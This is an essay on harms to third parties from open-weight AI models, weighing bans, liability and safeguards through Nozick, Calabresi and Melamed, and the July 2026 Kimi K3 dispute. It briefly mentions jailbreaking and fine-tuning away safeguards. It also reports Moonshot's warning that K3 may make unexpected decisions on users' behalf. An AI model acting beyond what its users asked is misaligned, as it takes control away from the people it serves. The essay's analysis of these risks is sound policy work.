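# Harms to third parties from open-weight AI models, and when a ban on release is proportionate

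## What releasing a model's weights does, and who bears the risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a website or an app. Publishing a model has benefits, but the developer cannot take it back. Misuse of the model, or a fault in it, can harm people who had no part in making or using it. Governments can allow publication and punish misuse, make developers pay for damage, test models and block the dangerous ones, or bar publication of the most capable ones by default. Which response they should choose depends first on what releasing a model changes.

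### Weights, and how much of a model they are

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers. The model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights determine how those operations transform the input. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report that training sets the weights by running the model through a great many examples. Training is the expensive part. It produces a set of files, and anyone who has those files, the software to run them and enough computing hardware can run the model.

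People who have the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it. This means continuing the training briefly on a smaller set of new examples, such as medical records or text in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from nothing.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code a programmer needs to rebuild the program. An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and the training process, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and treat openness as a spectrum, since a developer may publish any combination of weights, code, data and documentation. The framework is joint work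 by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Withholding the training data does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only the weights.

### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can record what users ask, suspend an account, correct a fault for every user at once and withdraw the model. These controls can fail. Users find wordings that trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, a practice known as jailbreaking, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through the service, which can also weaken the safeguards. But a developer who notices such misuse can still respond, for example by suspending the account or correcting the fault.

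Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run downloaded copies on their own machines, where the developer cannot see their requests, trace abuse to a particular user or suspend an account. The developer can issue a corrected version, but people must choose to install it, and anyone who wants the faulty version can keep it. Tse and colleagues add that a closed service can label its output as AI-made, with a watermark for example, whereas someone running a downloaded model can leave the label off.

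A developer cannot recall released weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on, even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, deletes the files. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users copy pieces from one another and no central party controls distribution. A licence can forbid certain uses, but such licences are hard to enforce. Supporters and critics of open weights agree on these points. An industry letter defending open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published, accepts that weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

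A developer therefore cannot undo a release, though it can open a closed model at any time. If it withholds a harmless model, it delays the benefits but can correct the mistake by publishing. After publishing a dangerous model, it can only try to limit the consequences. Withholding may still be the worse mistake if the model is useful and the danger slight, so this asymmetry does not settle any particular case. It does make it more valuable to know what a model can do before release. But NTIA pointed out that researchers do most of their work on models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

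Some harms from an open-weight model can also be undone, even though the model remains in circulation. If a thief uses the model to rob a bank customer, the bank can refund the customer.

### Who bears the risk

A third party is someone other than the developer or user who is exposed to a risk without having agreed to it. In the autumn of 2026, for example, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The banks and their customers had no say in DeepSeek's decision to publish models or the attacker's decision to use one.

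Economists call such a cost an externality, because it falls outside the decision that produced it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private laboratory as choosing a release policy to maximise π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm over time (with later harm discounted) and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory has to take into account. If χ is 0.1 and a release does $100 million of harm, the laboratory counts $10 million of it and somebody else bears the other $90 million. Laws that make developers pay for harm are meant to raise χ.

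The formula also leaves out some benefits, because profit does not include the good that a free model does for people who never pay its developer, such as a hospital that runs it locally or a researcher who finds a flaw in it. Commey's social planner, who stands for everyone, counts these benefits and all of the harm. A company following its own interest could therefore release too little or too much, so third-party harm alone does not show that there is too much openness.

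Third parties can be harmed by deliberate misuse, as in the Korean attacks, or by accident. Open weights make it easier for someone planning misuse to remove the model's refusals. Accidental harm can occur when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and weakens its safeguards without noticing, which Tse and colleagues list among the known risks. The flaw may also be in the original model. When many products are built on a few published models, a bias or security weakness in one of those models passes to every product built on it, and those products can fail together.

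Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K3, warned of one such trait in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). It said the model may show "excessive proactiveness", making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small obstacle or an unclear request. Moonshot advises anyone who needs firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. A careless software firm will not do that, and its customers may never learn which model they are dealing with. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, and that many people deal with AI without knowing it, in a text from a pharmacy or a query from their bank.

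Misuse and accidents look quite different to a court. Misuse involves a wrongdoer, whether or not the police find them, while an accident may involve only a chain of businesses that each adopted the model largely unchanged.

### What openness is good for

Open weights are beneficial largely for the same reasons they are risky. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own premises, so patient files and account data never reach the developer. Researchers can examine the parameters directly, which a closed service does not ordinarily allow. Some work on how models reason and why they misbehave requires this access. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about a model against the model itself.

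Another benefit of releasing weights is competition. A small company can build on a published model without paying for the training, which gives customers an alternative if a closed provider raises prices. Tse and colleagues also mention benefits to people whose languages or regions large developers have little commercial reason to serve.

Releasing a model's weights gives users local control because the developer can no longer recall the model. A school, a newspaper or a foreign government that has come to depend on it can be sure that the developer cannot switch it off. Any technical device that restored the developer's power to recall the model would take away some of this assurance.

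Finally, security teams can adapt an open-weight model to search their own systems for weaknesses and respond to attacks, without waiting for a closed provider's permission. This is the least settled item on the list, because people dispute how much defenders gain compared with attackers.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). For the eleven days in between, Moonshot offered the model only through its own apps and API, so K3 was in practice closed. The release did not make K3 fully open, because Moonshot withheld the training datasets (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*).

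K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte per number, which would come to about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, only 104 billion parameters are active at each step, which greatly reduces computation, but the machine must still keep the rest accessible. For efficiency, Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI, with fast connections between them. That is not a hard minimum, but nobody will run K3 on an ordinary laptop. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

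Therefore, not everyone who can download a model can use it. Commey says effective access begins when a person or group has both the weights and whatever else they need to use them. Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Authorities also have some leverage over large models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, where, as NTIA observes, a legal demand is more likely to work.

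These limits are weaker than they appear. A user can rent computing power instead of buying it, and other companies can host the model and sell access. One capable group can remove the safeguards and give the altered version to people who could not have removed them. K3 is also at the large end of the range. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

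Moonshot's K3 caused alarm in Washington well before anyone outside the company could download it. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the gap was small and K3 cost less to use. On 20 July, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the US administration were reviving plans that would amount to a ban on Chinese open models. Officials had considered several such plans in 2025, but colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked them all. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, effectively cutting off American access to their models without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

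A White House official then accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models (training K3 on their outputs). Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights.

Much of this argument was about trade, copying and national rivalry. The American proposals mostly targeted models from one country, so they were narrower than a general prohibition, which would ban all open-weight models regardless of what each can do. The proposals would also have applied to American customers and cloud companies, but Moonshot decided to publish K3, and an attacker with a copy of the weights doesn't need a contract with an American host.

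Industry responded with its open letter. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). The administration drew back for the time being, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Its August AI framework left out open models, and by mid-October the feared Entity List action had not come (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November the two House committees took the matter up again, warning that Chinese open-weight models were spreading through American business faster than anyone could track them. Their first recommendation was to build an American alternative.

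## Sorting the harms: can they be undone, how severe are they, can victims be compensated

A ban on one country's models covers all of them, whatever harm each might do. Those harms vary widely. A refund can undo a theft, but nobody can bring back a patient who died because ransomware shut down a hospital. To fit the law to the harm, lawmakers need to know whether the harm is reversible, how severe it is, and whether money could compensate the victims.

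### Three criteria

A harm is reversible if someone can restore the victim's earlier condition. Papers on open weights, including *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), often use "irreversible" to describe the release instead. Every open-weight release is irreversible in that sense, even if the model only transcribes speech, so the word doesn't distinguish dangerous releases from harmless ones. But an irreversible release can make a harm last longer. A fraud that the developer of a closed model might have stopped after ten victims may reach thousands with an open-weight model, although a refund would still undo each loss.

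Severity has two measures, the harm to each victim and the total harm. A fraud that takes $50 from each of a million people does $50 million of damage, as much as a fire that destroys a large factory. The factory's owner will almost certainly go to court, but few of the fraud's victims will do so over $50.

Whether a harm can be compensated depends on two separate questions. The first is whether money could make the victim whole. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives a strict test, under which compensation is full only if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Money can easily meet this test for a financial loss but cannot meet it for a death. The second question is whether a court could identify someone who owes the money and make that person pay. A phishing thief may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. A penniless thief is judgment-proof,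 meaning that he cannot pay the damages a court orders and so has no reason to fear them.

The developer is usually easier to find than the thief and has more money, but it may not be liable for a stranger's crime and may be in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false health advice, the firm's responsibility in its own country is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible.

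If money would help the victim but nobody can pay, an insurer or a public fund can step in. Tran notes that insurance can pay victims without settling who in a long chain of companies was at fault. But no fund can solve the problem if money would not make the victim whole.

A harm can be bad by one of these criteria and mild by the others. A theft of $500 million from a bank is severe, but it can be undone if the police recover the money. If someone leaks a person's medical diagnosis, nobody can make it secret again, even if the consequences turn out to be slight. A shop that an attacker forces to close for December cannot regain the lost trading time, but money can cover the lost profit. A charity whose attacker is never identified has nobody to sue for compensation, but it can restore its locked files from a backup.

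### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Nozick was a libertarian, so he thought any prohibition needed a justification. He pictures rights as a boundary around each person. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks why a society should forbid people to cross that boundary, and penalize those who do as well as making them compensate the victim, instead of letting people cross it as long as they compensate the victim in full.

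Part of his answer is that wrongdoers often escape. Let p be the probability that the authorities catch the offender, G the gain from the act, and K the offender's total loss if caught, including compensation, legal costs and the strain of a trial. Deterrence looks poor if pK is less than (1 − p)G. If a fraudster gains $10,000 from a theft and the police catch one thief in twenty, K must be more than $190,000 to outweigh the expected gain. If they catch one in a hundred, it must be more than $990,000. Compensation for a $10,000 theft is far below both sums, so the law adds punishment. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model has no account with the developer for the police to trace, which may lower p.

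Other injuries cannot be compensated. For these, a rule that allows an act only if the victim is fully compensated in effect bans the act, because nobody can meet the condition.

Nozick spends longer on fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But someone told by a stranger that he may break their arm next month, and will pay them $2,000 if he does, will spend the month in dread. Even if every victim received full compensation, people who were afraid but never attacked would receive nothing, so a society has a public reason to prohibit assault. Nozick thinks a warning that somebody may take a person's car and pay for all the inconvenience would not cause a month of anxiety.

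People have little reason to dread phishing if refunds are quick and certain. Nozick counts humiliation and disgrace among the things people may dread even when they expect compensation, and a sexual deepfake can cause both. A girl whose classmates have made such images of someone else may be afraid even if nobody has made one of her.

Nozick points out some weaknesses in his argument. It fails if the duty to compensate deters so many attacks that people stop worrying. People who grew up with a danger might learn to tolerate it, which would make their fear a weak basis for a prohibition. Fear can also be out of proportion, and a nervous public might dread a harmless model. Nozick partly guards against this by considering prohibition only for acts that cross the boundary of someone's rights.

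Publishing weights creates a chance that someone else will infringe a person's rights, though publishing does not itself infringe anyone's. Nozick asks how small a chance of harm can be and still violate a person's rights. He considers setting a threshold for the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, so that a smaller chance is enough when the harm is worse. But he finds no principled place to set it, because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a right and so gives no minimum harm to start from.

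This leaves three ways to treat a risky act. Society can forbid it, even when it turns out to hurt nobody, permit it provided that anyone it hurts receives compensation, or require payment to everyone exposed to the risk. Paying everyone exposed makes some sense for a risk of death, because people can use the money while they are alive. But Nozick expected the administrative costs to be enormous, and the misuse of an open-weight model could put most of the world at risk. Paying eight billion people even one dollar each would cost $8 billion.

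Allowing risky acts on condition that victims are compensated also assumes that whoever takes the risk can pay. Nozick is torn about people who cannot. Forbidding them to act restricts their freedom even though they may never hurt anyone, but if they are allowed to act, their victims may go uncompensated. The economist Steven Shavell later made inability to pay one of his main reasons for regulating dangerous activities in advance.

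If society prohibits a risky activity, it may owe something to the people it restricts. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without an accident. Losing the right to drive is a serious disadvantage where everyone depends on cars, so the people the ban protects should compensate the driver, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones. Nozick's compensation is for people left worse off than normal, and the manufacturer has only lost some profit.

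A developer barred from publishing a model looks like the manufacturer, because it can still sell access. A small clinic that must keep patient records on its own computers looks more like the driver if a general ban stops it from using the only kind of model it can run there. Under Nozick's principle, the people the ban protects should pay for the clinic's next-best solution. Requiring them to pay would also test whether the ban was worthwhile, since people who gained less from it than the clinics lost would be unwilling to do so.

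Nozick admits that he has not worked out the details of this principle. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that his larger attempt to justify the minimal state fails at every step. A reader can accept this and still agree that money cannot compensate the dead, or that fear spreads beyond the victims.

### Property, liability and inalienability

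*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. An entitlement is the law's decision about which side to favour in a conflict, for example by granting a right to clean air or a right to pollute. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it but must pay a price that a court or another public body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

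Liability rules are useful because bargaining is often impractical. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 people who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may fall through because some owners hold out for a bigger share of the $2 million surplus. The government can solve this problem by compelling the sale at an official price. Accidents present the same problem, since no driver can negotiate in advance with everyone the car might hit.

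A developer that needed consent from everyone its model might harm would be in a far worse position than the town, because a single refusal would stop the release of even a very safe model. This is a reason to make damages, rather than a veto, the starting point for accidental harm.

Calabresi and Melamed explain why courts punish robbers instead of just charging them for the value of the goods. A court can only estimate what the goods were worth to their owner. The robber, unlike the driver, also knew what he wanted and whose it was, so he could have made an offer. Criminal penalties deter people from replacing the owner's price with a court's price whenever it suits them.

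Someone who uses a model to steal is like the robber. Unless the developer built the model for crime, it is closer to the driver, because it knows at most that some users will hurt somebody. It can therefore be right to punish the user for a phishing attack and, at most, make the developer pay damages for it.

Calabresi and Melamed argue that the law should forbid a transaction, rather than rely on damages, in two cases. In the first, nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm. In the second, the victims are so numerous that nobody would pay the full price, and avoiding the harm is clearly cheaper. They apply this to the sale of land to a polluter, and they mention future generations who may inherit environmental hazards that they are "powerless to reverse". An engineered pandemic fits both cases, and its harm is also irreversible.

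If lawmakers are unsure who could avoid the harm most cheaply, damages have the advantage of testing whether an activity is worthwhile. If a polluter can pay for all the harm and still make a profit, the activity probably is. But the test works only if the polluter can pay. A developer with $5 billion that contributes to a $500 billion disaster can cover at most 1 per cent of the damage, so its willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that the release was worth the risk.

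Calabresi and Melamed also describe a remedy in which neighbours may stop a factory from polluting if they compensate it. This resembles Nozick's duty to the driver but is more generous. A developer barred from releasing a model would be compensated for its losses, whereas under Nozick's duty it would receive nothing if it still had a normal business. Legislatures are more likely than courts to use Calabresi and Melamed's remedy, because a court would struggle to work out how much each neighbour had gained and should contribute.

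### Other ways of sorting AI risks

No published scheme appears to sort the harms from open-weight models by all three criteria: whether they can be undone, how severe they are, and whether victims can be compensated. The table below combines these criteria, drawing on Nozick, Calabresi and Melamed, and recent work on AI policy.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, come closest to sorting harms by whether they can be undone, how severe they are and whether victims can be compensated. They argue that prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, and may be essential when it happens faster than a remedy can arrive. They warn that liability may undercompensate people who cannot afford lawyers and groups whose members each lose too little to sue. But they write about AI policy in general and sort harms by subject: disinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance,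 economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. Phishing and biological weapons both fall under security threats, although phishing mostly costs people money and a biological weapon could kill millions.

Safety engineers work with much longer lists. According to Zhang, MIT's AI Risk Repository brings together more than 1,700 risks. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that the repository has separate taxonomies of causes and domains. They designed their own catalogue partly as a checklist, so that engineers are less likely to overlook a risk, and they define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A lawmaker choosing between damages and a ban also needs to know whether money could compensate the victims.

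The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider whether a risk has significant social or economic impact, whether it can spread widely or materialise rapidly, and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse, according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The summary does not list compensation as a factor. Tran deals with compensation directly but sorts risks by their complexity and the time needed to respond. Tran says private insurers can handle simple harms with identifiable victims, a nuclear accident may need the state as insurer of last resort, and a catastrophe would exceed what any single state could remedy.

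### Five harms compared

The table applies only where the model made a real difference to the harm. If the attacker could have done as well with other tools, blocking the model would not have helped the victim. Required safeguards are precautions that either the developer or likely targets, such as hospitals, must legally take in advance.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | How severe is it? | Could money make victims whole? | Could a court make someone pay? | Response that fits |
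|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing fraud | Usually, with a refund | Varies by victim; large in total | Mostly | Rarely the thief; sometimes a bank | Criminal law on the use, with damages or refunds |
| Sexual deepfake | Partly; copies may remain | High for the victim | Only in part | Sometimes, if the victim can identify the maker | Criminal law on the use, with required safeguards |
| Ransomware in a hospital | Locked files, yes; deaths, no | High; sometimes fatal | For costs, but not for deaths | Rarely the attacker | Criminal law on the use and required safeguards |
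| Attack on a power grid | Lost power, yes; deaths, no | Very high across a region | For most business losses, but not for deaths | Unlikely; losses may exceed anyone's assets | Required safeguards; a release block if the model makes such attacks much easier |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Catastrophic | No | No | Release block |

A large total loss does not by itself justify a ban. Phishing might cost the public more in a year than an attack on one hospital, but most of the loss is money, which a refund can restore. Thieves need the model to write convincing messages, as do most of its honest users, so a government that blocked every model with this ability would block nearly all of them. Phishing counts as a mild harm only if victims are refunded, however, because a pensioner who loses a lifetime's savings and gets nothing back may never recover.

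Deleting a sexual deepfake from a platform does not remove the copies people have saved or make viewers forget it. Damages may pay for therapy and lost work and still leave the victim worse off by Nozick's test. American law has concentrated on the people who make and spread these images. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states prohibit them and that a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires platforms to remove them when notified. Most image models have many other uses, but a model tuned to undress people in photographs does not, so a targeted ban could cover it and leave the others alone.

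After a cyberattack on a hospital, staff can restore files from backups and an insurer can pay for cancelled operations, but nobody can help a patient who died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. Because such an attack can kill, punishing the attacker afterwards is not enough, and some of the safeguards belong in the hospital itself. Nozick measures compensation by what a reasonably careful victim would have lost, so a hospital without backups could not claim compensation for all its losses. This is hard on the patients, who did not choose the hospital's backup policy.

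The harm from an attack on the grid is only partly reversible, even though engineers can usually restore electricity. People who rely on medical equipment at home may die within hours, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. Victims may also go uncompensated, because the attacker may be a foreign state that no court can force to pay. Curl and Rozenshtein give attacks on critical infrastructure as an example of a harm that leaves little time to respond, which strengthens the case for acting in advance. Blocking a release is harder to justify if the model only saves an expert team some time than if it would let one amateur do the team's work.

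An engineered pandemic gets the worst grade in every column. The damages would exceed any developer's wealth, and the courts might not be working normally. The threat of prison does not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and expects to die too. Blocking release takes effect before the harm, as would required safeguards if they still worked on downloaded copies. The grades don't account for how likely a particular model is to help cause a pandemic, so lawmakers also need a rule for how likely that must be before they act.

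### Small harms that add up

Nozick imagines someone who costs every person in the United States twenty cents. With today's population of roughly 340 million, the total would be about $68 million, but no one person would gain by suing. A flaw in a popular open-weight model could cause the same kind of harm if thousands of shops used the model in their billing systems and it overcharged each customer slightly, because a court that looked at only one customer would call the harm trivial.

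The total is large, but money would still fully compensate every customer, so the size of the total is a reason to improve how courts collect damages rather than to ban the model. Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public and keep any unclaimed damages.

Small risks from many separate sources are harder to deal with. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, and each release has one chance in 1,000 of leading to a serious attack. Few people would worry about any one release, so a regulator that grades each one separately will pass them all. But if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious attack is about 63 per cent.

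Nozick discusses acts of this kind, where no single actor is responsible for the overall danger and removing one act would hardly reduce it. He sees a case for limiting the total but thinks banning every contributing act would be unnecessarily strict, since some could go ahead without ill effect. A central authority must then decide which acts to allow, perhaps by taxing each one or by judging which are valuable enough. A government could do this for new models by leaving most alone and examining the few that add most to the risk. It has much less control over models already in circulation.

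### Harms with no single victim

Applied mechanically, the three criteria would rank election disinformation close to an engineered pandemic. Voters cannot take back a vote they cast because of a fake video. The damage to a democracy could be severe, and a court could not easily put a monetary value on any individual's loss. This ranking would seem to call for a ban on release.

The lack of a price for a harm is a reason to doubt that damages will work, but it does not establish that a ban would be better. Calabresi and Melamed argue that when nobody can price a harm, the state must either ignore it or forbid the activity, and they add that the harm will not always be serious enough to forbid. Justifying a ban also requires evidence that the model contributes substantially to the harm, which is difficult to get when a voter has also heard the model's claim from relatives, politicians and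 television.

Even narrower laws against disinformation have met practical and legal problems. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that officials struggle to define "misleading" consistently and apolitically. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. Warnings about fakes can also do harm, because they make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording.

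A fake recording of a candidate released two days before an election has an identifiable victim and makes a specific false claim, so a court or a platform can act against it, though perhaps too late to affect the vote. A gradual loss of trust in the news has no such specific victim or claim for them to act on. Public education or support for reliable reporting may help, but a court could not determine how much of the loss one model caused.

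Some harms appear to have no victim because the people affected do not know they were wronged. If a bank uses a biased model to assess loan applications, the applicants it wrongly rejects may never learn why. An audit can identify them, so the bank can reconsider their applications and compensate them for losses caused by the delay. The law needs to require the audit, since people who do not know they have a claim will not sue.

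### Harms that change class

A harm's grade depends partly on how well the people it threatens are defended. A hospital that keeps tested backups away from its main network can recover from ransomware in hours instead of weeks, which puts fewer patients in danger. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences, where possible, over trying to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them. Their examples include AI systems that find and repair software flaws, better ventilation and faster vaccine development. They make an exception for nuclear weapons because they see no adequate defence against them. An engineered pandemic lies somewhere between ransomware and nuclear weapons, because ventilation and vaccines could greatly reduce deaths but could not reverse those that occurred.

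Grades can also get worse. Zhang cites early polling of experts which suggests that AI may favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Changes in institutions can also worsen a grade. If fraud grew so much that banks stopped refunding victims, phishing would become far less reversible for their customers, even if the thieves' methods stayed the same.

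A regulator therefore has to grade a harm for the years after a release as well as for the day of release. Suppose hospitals need two years to install proper backups. If a developer today publishes a model that is very good at ransomware, attackers will have it throughout those two years. The regulator could instead allow a staged release, in which hospitals' security teams use the model first and the developer publishes the weights later. The regulator should set a date to check whether the hospitals have installed the backups, because a block that continues after the reason for it has gone is unlikely to pass the proportionality test. Under that test, a restriction must go no further than it needs to.

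## The view that misuse should be punished and release left free

Many people in the software industry would rather governments punish those who misuse models and leave developers free to publish. A regulator that delays a model's release until hospitals have installed backups restricts a developer that has hurt nobody, to prevent crimes that strangers might commit.

### Responsibility follows control

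A model that can write a convincing phishing email can also write appointment reminders for a dentist. Publishing the model leads to theft only if someone decides to use it to steal. Theft, extortion, breaking into computers and murder are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. A government that wants to protect bank customers may therefore need more detectives rather than a law about model weights.

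Punishing misuse also spares honest users. Suppose ten million people download a model and 1,000 of them use it for fraud. Banning its release would have deprived the other 9,999,000 of it, and some fraudsters would have found another tool.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, develops this argument in *Responsibility follows control*. Anyone can copy Drupal's code and use it to run a fraudulent website. Buytaert holds the site's owner responsible for the fraud, because the owner controls what the site does. He holds the Drupal project responsible for the decisions it controls, such as how to handle a security flaw. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private while preparing a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade.

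More people share control over an open-weight model. The developer trains and tests the model and decides whether to release it. A repository such as Hugging Face controls the security checks on the files it hosts. A company that builds a product on the model decides what data the product can reach and which actions need a person's approval. If a model proposes deleting an article from a news site, for instance, the site's publishing software determines whether the deletion goes through and whether an editor can reverse it. Buytaert would hold the developer, the repository and the company each responsible for their own decisions, and users responsible for deliberate misuse.

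A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, adopts part of this view by defining anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights as the developer of the modified version. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards and republishes it could not pass the responsibility back to the original developer.

### Rules for uses instead of models

Buytaert once wanted software to have a regulator like the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines. He changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers the way governments regulate driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars need licences that they can lose. In many US states, a bar may also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

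Applied to AI, this means that a bank using a model to assess loan applications must obey lending law, whichever model it chose. The regulator can inspect the bank's decisions instead of having to predict everything the model might do. Project DISCO, a technology trade association's policy blog, similarly criticises New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, arguing that companies that adapt or deploy a model are better placed than its developer to judge risks that depend on context. It still supports some basic duties for developers, such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

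Rules of this kind work best on organisations that authorities can identify and locate. A criminal who runs a downloaded model builds the product himself and gives it whatever permissions he likes. Required approvals and logs can protect people from a careless company, but he will leave them out. The law can still punish him, and his targets can defend themselves, but nobody else in Buytaert's chain can stop him.

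The principle also doesn't show that release should always be free. The developer decides whether to publish, and if nobody could prevent a particular harm after release, that decision was the last chance to prevent it.

### The industry letter

The best-known defence of free release is the industry letter of 24 July 2026. The first version, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 that day, including OpenAI, and Google joined soon afterwards. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft put the number above 270 a day later.

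The count slightly overstates how many independent organisations signed. One signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobby group that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator launched in 2025, as the Chinese business site Huxiu pointed out in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026). Both firms also signed separately.

Much of the letter is about competition. The signatories argue that open weights spare small organisations the cost of training, let customers use a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one only for hard problems, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts how US export controls had forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer. Customers of a closed model have no copy of their own to use during such an outage.

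These are good reasons to value open weights, but they concern customers and competitors. A lower model price does little to help a third party who loses her savings to a fraudster using that model.

The signatories argue that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They expect open weights to help outsiders find and fix flaws and defenders keep up with attackers. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's reply, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

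The letter compares open weights with open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Huxiu objects that a programmer can read source code line by line but cannot read billions of parameters that way. Outsiders can usefully test an open-weight model, but they will find only the faults they think to look for.

The signatories also want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This makes sense for fraud, because police and banks can study the first cases and respond before there are many more, but protections against a pandemic should be in place before one happens. The letter does not propose any way to catch offenders or compensate their victims, so anyone who uses it to argue against restrictions needs another source for how misuse would be punished.

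### From monitoring to approval

US policy was once closer to the letter's position. In October 2023 President Biden asked NTIA, the telecommunications agency, to study open weights. NTIA received 332 public comments and concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to monitor the risks, for example by measuring how long open-weight models took to match the abilities of leading closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access.

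NTIA therefore left release free because of what it knew in 2024, not on principle. Someone who followed its advice might support restrictions today.

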